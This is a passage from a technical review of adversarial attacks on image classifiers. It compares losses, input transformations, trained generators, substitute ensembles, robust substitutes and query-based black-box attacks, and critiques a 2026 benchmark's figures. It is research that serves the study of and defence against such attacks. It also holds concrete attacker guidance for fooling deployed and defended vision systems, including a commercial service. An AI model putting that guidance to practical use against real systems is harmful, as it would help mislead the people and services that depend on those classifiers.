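The choice of target label can also change which loss works better, so testing only the easiest target can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues used the easiest target, the label that the network ranked second for the original image, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. When they used the lowest-ranked of the thousand labels, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%.

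The group also tested targeted images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, without querying it first. They had made the images using an ensemble of four networks. The target or a close equivalent appeared among the ten returned labels for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss, 8 with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy. The correct label disappeared from the list for 51 images with the logit loss, 44 with Po+Trip and 51 with cross-entropy, so cross-entropy removed the correct label as often as the logit loss but produced the target much less often.

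### Whether to push other labels down

Researchers disagree about how much weight a targeted attack should give to labels other than the target. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists a "restoring effect" among the difficulties specific to targeted attacks and cites two remedies. The triplet loss pushes the image away from its true label, and the other remedy suppresses every high-confidence label.

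Zhao and colleagues found contrary evidence. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the C&W loss, which raises the target's logit relative to its best rival, did about 20% worse on average than the plain logit loss. The gradient of the C&W loss doesn't vanish as the target's lead grows unless the confidence parameter $\kappa$ cuts it off, so vanishing gradients can't explain the difference if $\kappa$ was large enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lowering the rivals' logits interferes with raising the target's. Both sides could be partly right, since the triplet loss adds only a small push against one label and then switches off.

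The plain logit loss also has a weakness, because it can keep falling without limit. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) combined it with a term that rewards similar features and has a fixed maximum. The logit term outweighed the feature term, and the combination gained little.

*Logit Margin Matters* keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before computing it. One version divides them by a constant. If the constant were 5, a lead of 10 would shrink to 2, and with two labels the gradient would be −0.12 instead of −0.00005. Another version divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. The lead is then always 1, so with two labels the gradient stays at −0.27.

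### Changing the image at every step

Zhao and colleagues combined each loss with three additions to iterated FGSM: momentum, smoothing of the gradient, and random resizing and padding of the image. When they tested the additions one at a time, only the last made a large difference to targeted transfer. It replaces the gradient at $x'$ with the gradient at a randomly altered copy:

$$x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(T_k(x'_k)))\}$$

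Here $T_k$ is a new random transformation at each step. The perturbation has to raise the target class's score at many sizes and positions, so patterns that work only at one alignment with the substitute tend to cancel out. Smoothing the gradient approximates an average over shifted copies of the image, but uses the same shifts throughout the attack. Momentum steadies the search but does not make the gradient more general.

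Later attacks use stronger alterations. Object-based Diverse Input (ODI) renders the altered image onto a random three-dimensional object, with random lighting and viewpoint. The Self-Universality attack (SU) requires a random crop to have the target's label too, and rewards similarity between the features of the crop and those of the whole image. Everywhere Attack, as Wang and colleagues describe it, divides the image into small regions and feeds them to the substitute together, so that the attack covers every area a network might rely on. This suits targeted attacks well because evidence for the target in only one corner will not affect a victim model that relies on another part of the image.

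Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the features of the altered image with stored features of unaltered photographs at certain layers inside the network. The perturbation must then produce the target label despite interference from unrelated pictures. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) credits this with reducing overfitting to the substitute.

### Trained generators

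All of these attacks start from scratch on each image. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) instead trains a generator for a target class on additional images, using the substitute to evaluate its output. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for a new image directly. With one generator per label, an attacker trains only once to attack many images with the same target label, but must train repeatedly to use many labels. One generator can serve several labels, though *Two Heads Are Better Than One* notes that the attack weakens as the number of labels grows.

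Zhao and colleagues found the logit loss about as strong as TTP. With ResNet-50 as the only substitute, TTP reached 79.6% and 78.6% on two victim models, and the logit loss reached 75.9% and 72.5%. With four ResNets, the logit loss did better, reaching 99.4% and 97.7% against 92.9% and 89.6% for TTP. A later generator, M3D, trains against two discriminator networks and reduces the disagreement between them, on the theory that this disagreement limits transfer.

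### The gap on ImageNet today

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark runs many of these attacks and untargeted ones under common settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs with assigned target labels, a budget of 16/255 and a step of 1.6/255. The substitute is normally ResNet-50. Untargeted attacks get 10 iterations and targeted attacks get 300.

Five transformation attacks designed for untargeted use appear in both sets of results. The comparison below omits OPS because its targeted results are hard to interpret. Of the other four, L2T learns a combination of transformations at each iteration, STM blends in versions of the image in other styles, DeCoWA warps the image elastically, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it. The following averages cover the seven undefended victims, of which three are convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four are transformers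 or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Unlike the benchmark's own averages, they exclude ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% | 57.5 | 3.1 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% | 55.9 | 3.2 |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% | 64.2 | 5.2 |

The four attacks have similar untargeted success rates but very different targeted rates. All four succeeded on at least 99.9% of targeted images on ResNet-50 itself, so the differences come entirely from transfer. In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of about 80% for untargeted attacks and under 2% for targeted attacks, with a looser perturbation budget. Untargeted rates with one substitute have therefore changed little since then, while the best targeted rate has risen close to the untargeted rates. This comparison is rough because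 the two studies attacked different victim models.

L2T's small gap is also partly due to the settings. On Visformer, it produced the chosen label on 93.6% of targeted images but caused an error on only 88.0% of untargeted ones. Every targeted success is also an error, so the difference in goals alone can't explain this result. The targeted attack ran for 30 times as many iterations, and the untargeted version would probably improve with more. The table compares the two kinds of attack as researchers usually run them, and doesn't isolate the added difficulty of choosing a label. On ViT, L2T's targeted success rate was still well below its untargeted rate, at 41.5% compared with 63.2%.

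Methods built to disrupt features can fail as targeted attacks even on the substitute model. BFA, an untargeted attack of this kind, caused errors on about 81% of images across the seven victims. When run as a targeted attack, it produced the chosen label on 24.8% of images on the substitute, ResNet-50, and 3.7% on the victims.

### What the benchmark counts

Wang and colleagues define success only as a wrong label and give no separate formula for targeted attacks, but their targeted success rates must count matches with the target label for nearly every attack. On an adversarially trained victim, even weak untargeted attacks scored about 40%, while most targeted attacks scored between 0.0% and 0.2%. If the targeted rates counted any error, they would very likely be much higher, since this network makes many errors under even the weakest attacks.

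The targeted results for OPS don't fit the rest of the table. OPS scored 45.2% on the adversarially trained victim, where no other transformation attack exceeded 0.2%, but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. If these scores count only images classified as the target class, OPS succeeded more than twice as often against the hardened network as against the ordinary one. If they count any misclassification, 19.7% is implausibly low, because untargeted OPS causes errors on 98.8% of images.

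The row would make sense if matches were counted on the undefended networks and any error on the defended ones, but this is a guess. The undefended figures look plausible as matching rates. They average 23.7% over the seven victims, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues separately measured 4% to 20% for targeted OPS on three newer networks. The figures for the defended victims shouldn't count as evidence of targeted success until someone explains them.

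### Where the text and the results disagree

The benchmark's discussion of targeted attacks doesn't always match its numbers. The next table collects targeted rates on the substitute and their averages over the seven undefended victims:

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 | Seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Image | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Trained generator | 88.5% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Image | 99.8% | 54.0% |
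| CFM | Features | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Trained generator | 71.1% | 36.6% |
| ODI | Image | 98.8% | 21.9% |
| Logit | Loss | 57.2% | 14.6% |
| Logit Margin | Loss | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| FFT | Features | 97.3% | 9.2% |
| Po+Trip | Loss | 100.0% | 6.4% |
| SU | Image | 100.0% | 5.4% |

Wang and colleagues call Everywhere Attack the state of the art on nearly all the models, but on their own average, which includes ResNet-50 and the defended victims, L2T scored 56.6% and Everywhere 41.3%. Perhaps they meant only attacks designed for targeted use. Even so, the same average contradicts their broader claim that targeted transformation attacks generally beat untargeted ones. The four attacks designed for targeted use have a mean of 20.7%, while the other four, excluding OPS, have a mean of 30.4%.

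They also conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on logits, and name CFM, FFT and Po+Trip as the feature-level attacks. Only CFM supports this, because the plain logit loss beat the other two, and Po+Trip works on logits, according to the paper that introduced it. FFT is a fair example of a feature-level attack, since it fine-tunes an altered image by strengthening the target class's features and weakening the original class's, but it did worse than both Po+Trip and the plain logit loss. CFM's success may therefore owe more to its random mixing than to the layer where the mixing happens.

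The benchmark's logit result needs caution. The loss produced the target label on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, the network that supplied the gradients, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 100%. They also reported a much higher rate on VGG-16, 62.7% against the benchmark's 22.8%, with the same nominal substitute, budget and number of iterations. *Logit Margin Matters* reports results close to theirs. Zhao and colleagues used random resizing, which the benchmark may have left out. The weights could also differ, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer versions of the ResNets, whose training makes them more robust. Whatever the cause, the attack failed on 43% of images on the substitute itself, so the benchmark result is weak evidence of how well the logit loss transfers.

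A similar doubt applies to SU. *Enhancing the Self-Universality* reports an average gain of 6% over ODI, but in the benchmark SU does far worse than ODI. The original tests combined SU with other transformations, which could explain the difference.

### Defended victims

The benchmark includes adversarial training and four other defences. HGD and NRP use a second network to clean the image before classification. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies and takes a vote, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with an image generator. The table compares L2T with plain iterated FGSM, a weak transfer attack that gives a rough floor:

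| Defence | Iterated FGSM, untargeted | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 80.2% | 2.7% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 42.1% | 2.9% |

HGD gave almost no protection against L2T, whether the attack was targeted or untargeted. On the other four victims, the targeted success rates were close to zero, although the untargeted rates were still between 40% and 80%.

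Those untargeted rates overstate the attacks, especially on the adversarially trained network. Iterated FGSM, one-step FGSM and the momentum version scored 39.7%, 40.0% and 40.6% on it, although their rates on VGG-16 ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%. Attacks that differ this much in strength should not score almost the same unless something else causes most of the errors. Most likely, the network gets many of the photographs wrong without any attack, and the benchmark's formula includes those errors because it counts every answer that differs from the true label. If the network's error rate without an attack is near 40%, L2T added only about nine percentage points.

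*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids this problem by counting an untargeted attack as successful only if it changes the victim's answer. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a tighter budget of 4/255. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, nearly all of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time, and LGV, which attacks many variants of one substitute, reached 90.1%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the pure transfer attacks succeeded on 1.0% to 2.9% of images. Square, which sends queries and needs no substitute, did best at about 16%.

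More iterations greatly helped targeted attacks on ordinary networks but made little difference here. Running the untargeted transfer attacks five times as long raised their success on the robust network by at most about three percentage points. Stronger defences lowered the rates further, and every pure transfer attack stayed below 1.2% on a large Swin transformer with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. *RobustBlack* has no targeted tests, but a targeted attack can't succeed more often than images made the same way cause errors, so targeted success rates would also be very low at that budget.

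The choice of substitute explains part of this resistance. The attacks above used ordinary networks as substitutes. When Djilani and colleagues repeated them with robust substitutes, success against robust victims rose by about 6.4 points on average. The success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies the substitute's internal connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on the Swin transformer. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the same switch lowered success by an average of 35 points. Springer and colleagues had found that a slightly robust substitute helps against ordinary networks but a very robust one doesn't, and the substitutes Djilani and colleagues used were very robust.

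Targeted attacks seem to benefit from matching the substitute to the victim's defence as well. Li and colleagues attacked each of three adversarially trained networks in turn, with the other two among the substitutes. With random resizing, Po+Trip hit the target on 1.2% to 1.5% of images. Adding gradient smoothing raised the rate to between 8.4% and 18.1%, far above the near-zero rates in the benchmark, where the only substitute was an ordinary ResNet-50.

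## Which substitutes to combine and how to weight them

Early ensemble attacks used whatever networks were available and weighted them equally. Later methods change the weights, the way the gradients are combined, or the ensemble's members. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that changing the members makes far more difference than changing the weights.

### What the later methods change

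SVRE, short for stochastic variance reduced ensemble, keeps equal weights but corrects for the quirks of individual networks. It uses a standard technique from training on large datasets. At the start of each step, the attacker computes the average gradient $\bar{g}$ over all substitutes at the current image $x_0$. A series of smaller trial steps follows. At trial image $x_m$, the attacker picks one substitute $k$ at random and uses

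$$v = \nabla J_k(x_m) - \nabla J_k(x_0) + \bar{g}(x_0)$$

Suppose that at one pixel, substitute $k$ had a gradient of 0.50 at the start and has 0.45 now, while the average across substitutes at the start was 0.10. The corrected gradient is 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.05. Most of the gap between substitute $k$ and the others cancels out, leaving the starting average plus the change in substitute $k$'s gradient since then.

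AdaEA adjusts the weights during the attack and filters out parts of the gradient where the substitutes conflict. SMER attacks the substitutes one after another and sets their weights by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards choices that worked. CWA looks for an image where the loss is flat and the best points for the substitutes lie close together, on the theory that such an image will also fool a network outside the group.

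Three other methods use little computation to make many ensemble members from a network the attacker already has. Ghost Networks randomly switches off parts of the network and perturbs its skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. LGV continues training the network at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way, and attacks them in random order. MBA fine-tunes the network once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then draws members from that distribution.

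### One step with adaptive weights

A simplified rule, with invented numbers, shows how adaptive weights can change a single step of an untargeted attack. The attacker has three substitutes, A, B and C, and first makes a trial image with each one's gradient. The score $s_k$ is the average amount by which substitute $k$'s trial image raises the loss on the other two. The weights are then

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

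If substitutes A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, their weights are about 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25. Suppose their gradients at one pixel are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. Equal weights give an average of −0.033, so the pixel value goes down. The adaptive weights give 0.016, so it goes up by the same fixed amount. A filter like AdaEA's might leave this pixel unchanged, because C's gradient differs strongly from A's and B's.

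This rule favours substitutes whose gradients already work against the other substitutes. That may help if C's gradients are unusual and of little use for attacking the victim, but it may hurt if the victim resembles C.

### Equal weights in the untargeted benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran eight ensemble methods with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten iterations, usually with momentum. They list ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, all convolutional networks, as the substitutes. The four transformer victims (counting Visformer, a close relative) were not in the ensemble, so results on them are a cleaner test of transfer than the benchmark's overall average, which also includes the four substitutes and five defended victims.

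| Method | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean of these four | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 54.4% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 31.5% | 49.7% | 68.1% | 67.4% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 32.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| SMER | 33.0% | 51.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 23.9% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 49.9% | 39.7% | 59.7% |
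| Ghost | 18.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% | 9.9% | 24.7% | 43.9% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 35.8% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 58.8% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% | 71.0% | 74.1% |

The same momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone averaged a 22.8% success rate on the four transformers, so adding three networks with equal weights more than doubled the rate. Changing the weights then either helped very little or made the attack worse. SMER raised the rate by 0.9 percentage points, AdaEA and SVRE lowered it slightly, and CWA lowered it by almost 15 points.

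The results of Wang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it. Only AdaEA beats equal weighting on their overall average, by 0.3 points, and most of that comes from a single defended victim, HGD. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error for one victim is about three points either way. A paired comparison on the same photographs can detect somewhat smaller differences, but the reported differences are still too small and inconsistent.

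MBA's results support a different claim, that better members help. MBA's advantage may be larger than the table suggests, because the caption probably misdescribes some rows. Ghost fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but Inception v3 on only 51.6%, which would be very odd if both were substitutes, so Ghost's members probably all came from ResNet-50. If MBA's did too, varied copies of one network outperformed four separate networks. The benchmark attributes Ghost's weakness to a lack of diversity among its members. Ghost's 9.9% on Swin is below the 28.1% for ResNet-50 alone and may be an error.

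Other changes to a single substitute helped even more. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and averaged 82.0% on the same transformers. L2T, the learned combination of image transformations, averaged 79.6%. Wang and colleagues caution against ranking methods of different kinds, since an attacker can combine them. An attacker with time for only one improvement would still do better to improve the substitute or the transformation than the weighting of the ensemble.

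### A test where weighting did better

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, found much larger differences between the same methods. Their four substitutes were two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and Inception v3. They attacked 17 ordinary ImageNet victims with a budget of 8/255. All the attacks were untargeted. The table also includes CSA, which uses 28 saved training checkpoints of the four networks, and the group's own method, NAMEA:

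| Method | Transformers, momentum | Convolutional, momentum | Transformers, with resizing | Convolutional, with resizing | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 39.3% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 0.03 |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 70.4% | 0.21 |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 50.9% | 54.8% | 63.9% | 0.10 |
| CWA | 40.3% | 44.3% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.05 |
| SMER | 48.4% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 0.70 |
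| CSA | 50.5% | 55.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 0.51 |
| NAMEA | 58.7% | 63.2% | 77.5% | 83.7% | 0.91 |

(The paper prints 47.6% for AdaEA with momentum on convolutional victims, but the eight individual rates average 50.9%.)

The mix of substitutes may explain part of the disagreement with the benchmark. Transformers and convolutional networks have very different gradients, so how an attack combines them should matter more than it does for four convolutional networks. Running time is another likely reason. Per image, SMER took 23 times as long as equal weighting, and NAMEA about 30 times. The experiment doesn't show how well equal weighting would do with the same computing time, for example by averaging the gradient over many randomly resized copies of the image at each step.

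One of the group's own checks also weakens the case for learned weights. Two versions of NAMEA, one that averaged its gradients and one that reweighted them by reinforcement learning, both had success rates about 2.7 points below the full method's, so learned weights did no better than a plain average when the rest of the attack was the same.

NAMEA's main idea concerns where in the image each network looks. When Zou and colleagues covered the area that mattered most to ResNet-18, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by less than 10%. The areas one type of network ignores are therefore likely to matter to the other type. A single update works as follows:

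1. Starting from the current image, take 16 small steps with the ordinary gradient, each on a randomly chosen substitute.
2. Repeat these steps on a second copy, but each time fill the substitute's most important area with random noise before computing the gradient.
3. Add the final gradient from the second copy to the final gradient from the first, but only outside the important area. Then change the image along the sign of the sum.

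With $M$ equal to 1 inside the important area and 0 elsewhere, the combined gradient is

$$g = g_{\text{ordinary}} + g_{\text{masked}} \odot (1 - M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Leaving out the masked copy lowered average success by 9.2 points and leaving out the ordinary one lowered it by 7.4, so both contributed.

### Targeted ensembles in the benchmark

The benchmark's targeted results are far more uneven. Its table doesn't list the substitutes, but they were presumably the same four, at least for equal weights.

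| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | Mean of the four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99.7% | 40.4% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 0.6% |
| SVRE | 9.2% | 50.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| AdaEA | 19.9% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| RFCoA | 99.5% | 98.4% | 5.9% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
| SASD-WS | 90.5% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 66.8% | 38.0% |
| MBA | 97.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% | 39.4% | 40.7% |

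With equal weights, the untargeted attack fooled the transformers on 54.4% of images, while the targeted attack made them predict the target label on 0.6%. The targeted attack succeeded almost every time on three of the convolutional networks, so its images failed on the transformers because they were too specific to the networks used to make them.

AdaEA and SVRE failed before the transfer step. If the four convolutional networks were the substitutes, AdaEA usually missed the target on three of its own members, so its result on the transformers is weak evidence about transfer. Its 78.2% on Inception v3 would be consistent with weights concentrated on one network, but the benchmark doesn't report the weights. Both methods came from research on untargeted attacks, and their settings may not suit a targeted attack of 300 iterations.

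The two methods that transferred well, SASD-WS and MBA, both changed the substitutes. SASD-WS retrains a network to have a flatter loss, using the network's own earlier predictions as a guide, then rescales the weights to approximate an average over many pruned versions. It had the best average, 42.2% against 40.5% for MBA, although MBA did slightly better on the transformers. RFCoA optimises features across several classifiers and converts them back into an image. It was designed for attacks on physical objects, which may explain its weak transfer here.

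Even the best of these results is well below the average targeted rate of 73.7% that L2T achieved on the same transformers with ResNet-50 alone. The 0.6% for equal weights also isn't representative of targeted ensembles in general. Zhao and colleagues used several substitutes, random resizing and ordinary cross-entropy and got more than 80% on a held-out network, although their networks were more alike.

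### More members or more varied members

Zou and colleagues repeated their untargeted tests with six and eight substitutes. The six-member group added BiT-101, a large ResNet, and Swin-T, a small transformer. The eight-member group also included DenseNet-121 and ConViT-B. Average success over the 17 victims, with random resizing, rose for every method:

| Method | 4 networks | 6 networks | 8 networks |
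|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 56.4% | 66.4% | 72.0% |
| AdaEA | 59.1% | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| SMER | 75.1% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| CSA | 64.4% | 75.9% | 88.2% |
| NAMEA | 80.4% | 90.4% | 95.2% |

In CSA's row, both ensembles had 28 members. One used seven checkpoints of each of four networks, and the other used three or four checkpoints of each of eight. Doubling the number of networks raised success by almost 24 points, so variety mattered a great deal even when the ensemble didn't grow.

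However, the added networks weren't chosen independently of the victims. ConViT-B was both a substitute and one of the 17 victims, which can explain at most 2.4 points of the gain for equal weights, since each victim makes up one seventeenth of the average. Other victims were closely related to new members, such as Swin-B, BiT-50 and two DenseNets. NAMEA also took more inner steps as substitutes were added, so its larger ensembles used more computation.

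The group varied the balance between network types too, using NAMEA with iterated FGSM:

| Substitutes | Transformer victims | Convolutional victims |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks only | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Three convolutional, one transformer | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| Two of each | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| One convolutional, three transformers | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| Transformers only | 41.1% | 26.6% |

The ensembles with two or three transformers did better on both types of victim than either single-type ensemble. The ensemble with one transformer did best on convolutional victims, but it did worse on transformer victims than the transformers-only ensemble. Going from two transformers to three raised average success on transformer victims by 5.4 points, but 3.8 of those points came from a single victim, Swin-B. The added substitute was Swin-T, a smaller model from the same family, and success on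 Swin-B rose from 21.8% to 56.1%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on having a substitute from the same family, which is a reason to include several families.

The simple gradient model used earlier for equal averaging shows why close relatives add less. In that model, each gradient has a shared part of length 0.2 and a part particular to the network. Suppose the particular parts are no longer independent, and any two have a cosine of $\rho$. The cosine between the average of $K$ gradients and the shared direction becomes

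$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.96\,\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}}$$

This is 0.38 for four independent networks and 0.25 for four related networks with $\rho = 0.5$. Adding more networks related to the same degree would raise the latter to at most 0.28, so four independent networks would be better than any number of these related ones.

This suggests choosing substitutes whose gradients have low cosine similarity to each other, which an attacker can measure without access to the victim. But low similarity isn't enough, because a network that shares nothing with the victim would also have it. Gradients at the original image may also fail to reveal that networks are related. The ResNets that Liu and colleagues tested had nearly perpendicular gradients, yet targeted images transferred relatively well among them. Comparing gradients at partly altered images, or testing transfer between the attacker's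 own substitutes, might be a better guide.

Zou and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, the $1/K$ result from the study of up to 64 substitutes suggests that doubling the number of independent networks, whether from four to eight or from 32 to 64, would roughly halve the gap in loss.

### Robust networks as substitutes

Researchers disagree on whether adversarially trained networks make better substitutes. Part of the dispute disappears once the type of victim is clear. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine untargeted attacks on a collection of 181 models. On each dataset they used several ordinary substitutes and three defended ones: the least robust, the median and the most robust in a white-box test. The table gives the average rise in the victims' error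 rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset and victims | Ordinary substitutes | Least robust | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Attacks worked best when the substitute and the victim were both ordinary or both defended. With the VNI-FGSM attack, switching from ordinary substitutes to the median defended one raised the damage to defended CIFAR-10 victims from 3.4 points to 17.2.

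Fenaux and colleagues also report that robustness is "not a significant factor" in transfer, but this result comes from a narrower test on CIFAR-10 in which every substitute and every victim was defended. For ten substitutes chosen for increasing robustness, the correlations of robustness with attack success were between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten substitutes, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual threshold, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

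*Defense That Attacks* reports that robust substitutes are better against both kinds of victim. Its experiment used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack was untargeted and followed gradients accumulated along a path from a black image to the real one. The victims' remaining accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs was:

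| Substitutes | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained victims already got roughly a third of unaltered photographs wrong, so they had less accuracy to lose. The bottom row therefore doesn't support the paper's implication that they were easier to fool than the ordinary victims. Comparing the two rows within a column avoids this problem, and the robust substitutes did better in both columns.

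The two studies therefore agree about defended victims and disagree about ordinary ones. The choice of attack alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because all nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested did better on ordinary ImageNet victims with ordinary substitutes. The perturbation budget and the strength of robust training are more promising explanations. *Defense That Attacks* allowed changes of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that Fenaux and colleagues allowed on ImageNet, and perturbations from robust networks may need a larger budget to work. Djilani and colleagues also used 4/255, and they too found that robust substitutes did much worse against an ordinary ResNet-50. *Defense That Attacks* also trained its robust networks to withstand changes of only 2/255, and such mild robustness may preserve more of the features that ordinary networks use. No experiment has varied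 budget and training strength separately while keeping everything else fixed, so either could be the cause.

LGV's results fit the idea that strong robustness makes a substitute less effective for attacking ordinary networks. LGV continues training the substitute at a high learning rate, without any adversarial images. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, it raised ordinary victims' error by 89.5 points, while the other eight attacks raised it by at most 26.8 points from the same network. The extra training probably removed much of the substitute's robustness and restored features that ordinary networks share.

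Neither study tested targeted attacks. Fenaux and colleagues chose untargeted ones because they are easier to carry out. The best evidence on targeted attacks is still the finding by Springer and colleagues that making a substitute slightly robust helps, but making it much more robust doesn't.

An attacker often won't know whether the victim is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a type of substitute and the defender picks a type of victim. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the victim's total error rate was:

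| Substitute | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The attacker's best strategy is to use a defended substitute about 95% of the time, which guarantees an average error of 36.1% whatever the defender chooses. The victims misclassified 24% to 28% of images without an attack, so the attack accounts for less than half of that error. The game assumes the attacker must pick one type of substitute. An ensemble of both types might do reasonably well against either victim, but the study didn't test one.

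## Using queries together with an ensemble

An attack that relies on transfer alone succeeds less often when it must produce a chosen label than when any wrong label will do. An attacker who can keep querying the victim about the same image will often achieve either goal eventually, and the main difference is then that the targeted attack needs more queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports results for both goals on the same ImageNet classifiers. One attack, GFCS, needed an average of 14 queries to make VGG-19 give any wrong label and 101 to make it give a chosen one.

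### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the victim's gradient one pixel at a time. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, that would take 536,406 queries per gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead tried random noise patterns that cover the whole image. They query the victim with each pattern $u_i$ added and then subtracted, and combine the answers:

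$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_t(x+\sigma u_i) - p_t(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $p_t$ is the victim's probability for the target label and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Suppose adding a pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.0012 and subtracting it gives 0.0008. The pattern gets a positive weight in the sum, while a pattern that gives the same probability both ways gets a weight of zero. The attacker takes an ordinary PGD step along the sum and repeats. With 50 patterns, each step takes 100 queries.

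Such an estimate is very rough. In a space of 150,000 pixel values, even the best combination of 50 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the true gradient. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different networks, so a single substitute's gradient is about as accurate and requires no queries. But the errors in the random estimate change at every step and tend to cancel over a long attack, whereas the substitute's errors stay similar. That probably explains why gradient estimation reaches nearly every target label and simple transfer doesn't.

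### When the victim shows only its top labels

Commercial services often return scores for only a few top labels. An untargeted attack can still work, because the true label starts at the top and the attacker can see its score. In a targeted attack, the target label may be too far down the list for the service to return its score, so the attacker can't see how small changes to the image affect it.

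Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting from a photograph of the target class and working towards the photograph they want to disguise. They alternate between moving the image as close to that photograph as possible while keeping the target label in the visible list, and raising the target label's score again. The attack ends when the image is within the perturbation budget and the target label ranks first.

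If the victim returns no scores at all, they substitute a measure of stability. They add slight random noise to the image 50 times and record how well the target label keeps its rank. The table gives their results on Inception v3 with random targets and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255:

| What the victim returns | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
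| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

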